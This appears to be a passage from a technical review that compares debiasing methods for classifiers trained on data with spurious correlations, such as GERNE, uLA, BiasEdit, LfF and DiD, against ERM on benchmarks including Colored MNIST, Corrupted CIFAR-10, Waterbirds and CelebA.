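For Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, this report uses the ERM score of 25.82% from Tsirigotis and colleagues. Asaad and colleagues give 28.52% with the same standard deviation, so two digits were probably swapped. With 28.52%, the gain would be 17.1 points.

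On Colored MNIST, GERNE's gain over ERM falls from 42 points to 9 because ERM improves by 47 points and GERNE by only 14. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gain barely changes.

The difference is easier to understand relative to how much ERM could improve. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained ERM networks on unbiased versions of both datasets and measured 94.1% on Colored MNIST and 67.9% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. If these are rough upper limits, GERNE closes the following shares of the gap between ERM and the limit.

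| Conflicting share | Colored MNIST, gap | Closed by GERNE | Corrupted CIFAR-10, gap | Closed by GERNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 59.0 points | 71% | 44.8 points | 38% |
| 1% | 42.1 points | 76% | 42.1 points | 47% |
| 2% | 28.3 points | 76% | 37.9 points | 53% |
| 5% | 12.0 points | 74% | 28.5 points | 60% |

On Colored MNIST, GERNE closes about three quarters of the gap at every share of bias-conflicting images, so its gain shrinks with the gap. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the gap shrinks more slowly and GERNE closes a growing part of it, so its gain stays roughly the same. One reason may be that photographs vary more than digits. At 0.5%, each class has only about 25 bias-conflicting images, which may be enough to learn the shape of a seven but not the varied appearance of ships.

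Poor detection explains little of this pattern. At every share, true group labels raise GERNE's score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points on Colored MNIST and 5 to 6 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

Pretraining may explain some of the steady gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10, because GERNE starts from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while the ERM scores look more like those of networks without pretraining. Kuang and colleagues measured 35.4% for a randomly initialised ResNet-18 with 2% bias-conflicting examples, above the 30.1% in the table. They also measured the upper limit without pretraining, so the limit for GERNE's network may be higher. On Colored MNIST, GERNE uses a small network without pretraining.

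The columns also differ in supervision. According to Tsirigotis and colleagues, LfF, DFA and LC used bias labels for validation, whereas ERM did not. In describing this experiment, Asaad and colleagues don't say what data they used to tune GERNE. It is therefore unclear whether a developer with only in-distribution validation data could achieve any of the gains in the table.

uLA does meet that restriction, and its gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10 grows when bias-conflicting examples become less rare. At 0.5% it scores 34.4%, 11 points above ERM. At 1% it scores about 62%, a gain of some 37 points. Tsirigotis and colleagues don't explain the jump, but with half as many bias-conflicting examples there is less to learn from and less to choose a model by. The gain can therefore be small at both ends, when ERM already does well and when a method has too little to work with.

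BiasEdit avoids the second problem by making its own bias-conflicting images. Seo and colleagues measured accuracy on bias-conflicting test images after choosing checkpoints on in-distribution data.

| Conflicting share in training | Colored MNIST, ERM → BiasEdit | Gain | BFFHQ, ERM → BiasEdit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% → 91.3% | +90.7 | 38.0% → 62.5% | +24.5 |
| 1% | 37.8% → 92.7% | +54.9 | 54.5% → 69.4% | +14.9 |
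| 5% | 76.8% → 91.7% | +14.9 | 76.9% → 82.7% | +5.8 |

BiasEdit's accuracy on Colored MNIST hardly changes, so nearly all of the change in its gain comes from ERM.

### What pretraining contributes

Tsirigotis and colleagues tested uLA with three self-supervised methods on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples. All three learn from the training images without labels.

| Method | Group-balanced accuracy |
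|---|---|
| ERM | 25.8% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 38.3% |
| uLA with Barlow Twins | 50.1% |
| uLA with BYOL | 59.7% |
| uLA with MoCoV2+ | 62.5% |

The choice of pretraining method makes a difference of 12 points, about as much as Group DRO gains over ERM by using group labels. Barlow Twins trains a network to make its features uncorrelated with one another. Tsirigotis and colleagues suggest that this works less well here because the correlations in the biased training data differ from those in the balanced test data.

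Unlike the table, another experiment in the same paper separates the effect of pretraining from that of logit adjustment. It compares networks trained from scratch or from a self-supervised starting point, with either the ordinary loss or logit adjustment. All the models were selected using bias-labelled validation data.

Pretraining helped little on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and CelebA when followed by finetuning with the ordinary loss, but it helped much more when combined with logit adjustment. This makes sense because finetuning on biased labels still rewards using the spurious attribute, even if the pretrained features also represent the true one. On sMPI3D, however, most of the improvement came from pretraining itself.

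Pretraining on a large outside dataset can improve ERM's accuracy more. Kuang and colleagues list ERM at 35.3% on bias-conflicting BAR images, using a randomly initialised ResNet-18 and 5% bias-conflicting training images. Lee and colleagues reported 82.7% with a pretrained ResNet-18 and the same share of bias-conflicting images. Pretraining is the most likely reason for this 47-point difference, although the experiments may differ in other ways.

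The room for improvement changes accordingly. DFA gains 24 points over ERM in Kuang and colleagues' results, from 35.3% to 59.1%, while bias amplification raises accuracy by only 1.7 points in Lee and colleagues' results. SIFER's 30-point gain on BAR is measured against the same 35.3% ERM score, which is further evidence that much of that gain comes from pretraining.

A pretrained network can still leave a large gap. Jo and colleagues found that pretrained ERM networks trailed Group DRO by 28 points on Waterbirds and 42 points on CelebA.

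### How strong and how widespread the bias is

In the usual benchmarks, almost every training example contains a strong spurious cue. Kuang and colleagues argue that biases in real data are typically weaker and affect fewer examples. They measure the strength of a bias and the share of examples it affects separately.

The magnitude of a bias describes how much one value a of the spurious attribute z changes the distribution of the classes y:

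$$M_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid z=a)}$$

This is the KL divergence between the overall class distribution and the class distribution among examples with z = a. It is zero if the attribute value carries no information about the class. The comparison with the overall distribution matters because P(y | z) alone can be high even when the attribute is irrelevant. If 95% of all comments are neutral, 95% of the comments that contain an irrelevant word will be neutral too.

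The prevalence of the bias is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above a threshold κ:

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\,M_a > \kappa} P(z=a)$$

On Waterbirds, the training counts give a magnitude of 0.96 for water backgrounds and 0.43 for land backgrounds. With κ = 0.1, both count as biased and the prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues also find a prevalence of 1 for the other benchmarks they examine, but only 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS. COCO is a large collection of web photographs in which skateboards appear mostly with men. COMPAS contains risk scores for people convicted of crimes, and the biased attribute is race.

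They also give a theoretical reason to expect low prevalence. With two classes and two attribute values, both values can be strongly biased only if the attribute is about as common as the class it goes with. If the attribute and the class are both rare, the common attribute value has a bias magnitude close to zero.

Suppose 5% of chest X-rays show pneumonia and 5% carry a particular hospital's metal token. Among X-rays with the token, 90.5% show pneumonia, compared with 0.5% of those without it. The magnitude is 2.04 for X-rays with the token and 0.07 for those without it. Only the X-rays with the token exceed κ = 0.1, so the prevalence at that threshold is 5%.

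Kuang and colleagues call examples without a biased attribute value bias-neutral, but the bias can still cause errors on them. A classifier that relied only on the token would be right on 99% of these X-rays but would miss every pneumonia patient without a token, all of whom count as bias-neutral. A low prevalence therefore doesn't guarantee high worst-group accuracy.

The evidence that benchmarks are unrepresentative is also limited. Kuang and colleagues show that, besides COCO and COMPAS, two tables of personal data (on income and credit) don't follow the usual benchmark pattern. But CelebA, which consists of real photographs, does follow it when the task is to recognise heavy make-up and gender is the spurious attribute.

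#### Existing methods on weaker biases

Kuang and colleagues made four versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, each with ten classes and ten attribute values:

- In the unbiased version, the attribute carries no information about the class.
- In the weak version, each attribute value goes with its own class in 50% of cases.
- In the single-value version, one attribute value goes with its class in 98% of cases.
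- In the standard version, all ten values do so, as in the usual benchmarks.

The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set. BE is the extension that amplifies the first model's bias.

| Dataset and version | ERM | LfF | LfF + BE | DFA | DFA + BE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | 94.1% | 70.2% | 84.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |
| Colored MNIST, weak | 91.7% | 69.7% | 83.5% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
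| Colored MNIST, single value | 89.8% | 63.4% | 82.3% | 72.2% | 80.2% |
| Colored MNIST, standard | 53.4% | 64.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, unbiased | 67.9% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 58.5% | 58.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weak | 64.3% | 55.4% | 54.0% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, single value | 65.1% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard | 35.4% | 39.0% | 36.6% | 39.5% | 38.6% |

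All four debiasing methods beat ERM on the standard version and lose to it on the other three, by 7 to 27 points.

Kuang and colleagues trace the losses to the biased reference model. When most images contain no strong spurious cue, the reference model has to learn the true feature to classify them. Its loss on these images is therefore low, and Learning from Failure gives them little weight when it trains the second network. As a result, the second network learns little from images that show the true feature without a strong spurious one. Kuang and colleagues confirmed these low weights on the single-value version of Colored MNIST.

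Debias in Destruction (DiD) damages the true feature in the images used to train the reference model. For object and digit recognition, it cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys shapes but keeps colours and textures. The second network still trains on intact images.

| Version | Colored MNIST, ERM | LfF + DiD | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM | LfF + DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 94.1% | 93.2% | 67.9% | 57.3% |
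| Weak | 91.7% | 91.2% | 64.3% | 62.8% |
| Single value | 89.8% | 89.1% | 65.1% | 63.1% |
| Standard | 53.4% | 68.0% | 35.4% | 41.6% |

DiD removes most of the harm on Colored MNIST, but ERM still has the highest average accuracy on all three less biased versions of both datasets. On the single-value version of Colored MNIST, LfF with DiD correctly classifies 90.5% of the bias-conflicting images, compared with 85.3% for ERM, a benefit that average accuracy doesn't show.

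DiD doesn't need labels for the spurious attribute, but the developer has to know what kind of feature defines the class. Kuang and colleagues shuffle patches for most image datasets but remove colour from CelebA photographs, because the class is hair colour. The gain also depends on the patch size. On the single-value version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, a patch size of 8 gave 63.1%, while the three other sizes gave 54% to 55%, close to the result without shuffling.

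#### How worrying are these losses?

Kuang and colleagues ran the baseline methods with the default settings from the original papers. Those settings were chosen for strong biases, so better tuning might reduce the losses.

A developer could also notice many of the losses before using the model. If the training data are unbiased, a validation set drawn from them is unbiased too. Ordinary validation accuracy would then show that LfF is 24 points worse than ERM on Colored MNIST, and the developer would keep ERM. Selecting on in-distribution data works poorly only when the bias is strong. The greater danger is applying a debiasing method with fixed settings without comparing it with ERM.

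In the weak version, each of the ten colours has a bias magnitude of 0.37, so every image would count as having a biased attribute value at the threshold of 0.1 that Kuang and colleagues apply to COCO and COMPAS. By that threshold the bias is widespread, although they describe it as low in both magnitude and prevalence. The weak version therefore mainly tests how the methods respond to a weaker bias, and the single-value version tests how they respond to a rarer one.

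### Several biases at once

A dataset can have more than one spurious attribute. For a smile-recognition task, Seo and colleagues rearranged CelebA so that smiling people were mostly female and young, while people who weren't smiling were mostly male and older. In the table, in-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data with the same biases as the training data.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
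|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6% | 46.9% |
| LfF | 62.2% | 51.1% |
| LfF + BE | 38.2% | 34.8% |
| SoftCon | 96.9% | 51.8% |
| DeNetDM | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| DFA | 79.6% | 53.8% |
| SelecMix | 79.8% | 50.4% |
| BiasAdv | 95.6% | 46.3% |
| BiasEdit | 96.5% | 63.4% |

The best earlier method, DFA, raises worst-group accuracy by 7 points but lowers in-distribution accuracy by 17. LfF with bias amplification does worse than guessing on both measures. Its in-distribution accuracy of 38% suggests that it learned to predict the opposite of what gender and age indicate. BiasEdit raises worst-group accuracy by 16.5 points and barely lowers in-distribution accuracy, though it still misclassifies more than a third of the worst group.

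Reweighting is harder when the data has two biases, because few examples break both correlations. If 5% of the examples break each one and the two are independent, only 0.25% break both. A method that gives more weight to smiling men will mostly give it to young smiling men, so the network can still use age. Reducing one bias can leave the other as the easiest way to lower the loss.

BiasEdit corrected both biases by using the two highest-ranked keywords for each class, which were "female" and "young" for smiling people and "male" and "middle-aged" for the others. A developer wouldn't normally know to use two keywords.

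In the keyword rankings for other datasets, "leash" and "grass" follow "brown" for dogs in Dogs & Cats, and both could be further spurious attributes. For young people in BFFHQ, "hair" and "dress" follow "woman" and seem to describe the same bias again. For zeros in Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, the third keyword is "circle", which is part of what makes a digit a zero, so editing all of the top three keywords would damage the class itself.

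### How researchers define the groups

CelebA has eight groups instead of the usual four when it is split by two attributes and two classes. The same classifier can have a different worst-group accuracy depending on how the groups are defined, because averaging over an attribute that isn't used to define them can hide low accuracy within a group.

Results on CivilComments suggest how large this effect could be. With the usual 16 groups, DFR reached 70.1% in Kirichenko and colleagues' results, 14.5 points above the corresponding ERM network. With the four merged groups that LaBonte and colleagues used, it reached 81.8%, 20.4 points above the corresponding ERM network. Training and tuning also differed between the two experiments, so the group definition may explain only part of the difference.

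Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be lower when there are more groups because of sampling noise. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on every group and each group has 100 test examples, its lowest measured accuracy will average about 76% with four groups and about 73% with 16. This effect matters most when some groups are small. It affects both ERM and debiased models, but it can distort comparisons between papers that define the groups differently.

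### Wrong labels

Wrong labels make a biased model's mistakes less useful for finding bias-conflicting examples. In the earlier estimate for Waterbirds-like data, 28% of the flagged images are mislabelled if 2% of all labels are wrong. The same calculation gives 68% if 10% of all labels are wrong and 89% if 30% are.

Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters by flipping training labels at random. They compared POTER with Group DRO, AFR and KNN-RAD, which corrects labels using each example's nearest neighbours before retraining the last layer. All four methods used group-labelled validation data, and Group DRO also used group labels for training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

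| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, AFR | 80.9% | 69.4% | 67.7% | 58.8% |
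| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Correct attribute labels don't protect Group DRO from wrong class labels. If 10% of the class labels in Waterbirds are wrong, about 350 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird", and about 50 of the 56 real waterbirds on land keep their correct label. If the groups are defined by the observed labels, almost nine tenths of the "waterbirds on land" are landbirds. Group DRO then focuses on reducing the loss of a group made up mostly of mislabeled images.

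POTER is more robust because it weights images by their similarity to its reference set, not by their loss. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird has different features from the reference waterbirds and gets a low weight. This protection depends on correct labels for the reference images.

Noise can also affect some groups more than others. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the bias-conflicting groups of Waterbirds and among the blond men in CelebA. With 10% of the labels in these groups wrong, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on CelebA. With 60% wrong, it fell to 7.5% and 63.7%, while POTER reached 78.3% and 84.8%. At 60%, most of an example's bias-conflicting neighbours may also have the wrong label, so KNN-RAD's use of neighbours to correct labels can add errors.

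The comparison with added noise omits ERM, so it shows how far the methods' accuracy falls but not how their gain changes. ERM was tested on a two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which a quarter of the labels are wrong by construction. Worst-group accuracy was 3.4% for ERM, 53.5% for AFR, 67.3% for *Just Train Twice* and 72.5% for POTER. The gain can therefore be large despite substantial label noise if ERM does very badly, at least when the validation data has group labels.

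### Text, web images and medical images

Results on text datasets also show how much the gain depends on the gap ERM leaves. Kuang and colleagues tested *Just Train Twice* with and without DiD on two text datasets and on CelebA. For text, DiD shuffles the words in the reference model's training data, because the spurious attributes are individual words while the class depends on the meaning of the whole sentence. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

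| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4% (80.1%) | 50.9% (92.1%) | 45.6% (95.8%) |
| JTT | 73.0% (80.5%) | 59.5% (91.3%) | 73.1% (80.5%) |
| JTT + DiD | 75.7% (81.6%) | 65.9% (91.6%) | 81.6% (86.9%) |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 78.7% (82.1%) | 80.2% (83.9%) | 91.5% (92.0%) |

On MultiNLI, ERM's worst-group accuracy is only 2 points below Group DRO's, and *Just Train Twice* lowers it, with or without DiD. On CivilComments, the gap is 29 points, and *Just Train Twice* raises worst-group accuracy by 9 points, or 15 with DiD. The CivilComments gap may be overstated, since the Group DRO score is about 10 points above those in other papers. The *Just Train Twice* runs also used the method's original settings, which Liu and colleagues chose using group-labelled validation data.

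BiasEdit raised mean accuracy by only 2.5 points on the web images of doctors and nurses, and DeNetDM, the only other debiasing method tested on them, raised it by 1.2. Poor editing doesn't seem to be the main reason for BiasEdit's small gain. Seo and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 80 randomly chosen edited images on a five-point scale, and the average scores were 4.1 for making the intended change and 4.3 for preserving everything else. The classifier still got only 53.1% of the bias-conflicting images right, so editing gender alone left most of the problem unsolved.

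Medical data are often scarce as well as biased. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses few images and a very strong correlation in both the training and the validation data to match these conditions. It compares Group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions.

The methods that need group labels were tested with both true labels and labels inferred with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced a network's predictions, much as ExMap does. It had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, the conditions in which a developer is most likely to need inferred groups.

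Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) improved generalisation most consistently. It edits an image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit has probably altered a spurious attribute, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. CFKD needs no group labels and can create groups that are missing from the data. But the teacher is a domain expert or an unbiased model used in place of one, so the method replaces group labels with another form of supervision.

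Delzer and Bender also found that too few minority examples in the validation set made model selection unreliable. This can happen even with perfect group labels. Suppose one model classifies 80% of a minority group correctly and another 60%, and the validation set has five examples from this group. If the models' errors are independent, the better model scores higher only 64% of the time. The two tie 21% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 14% of the time. With 50 examples, the better model would score higher about 98% of the time.
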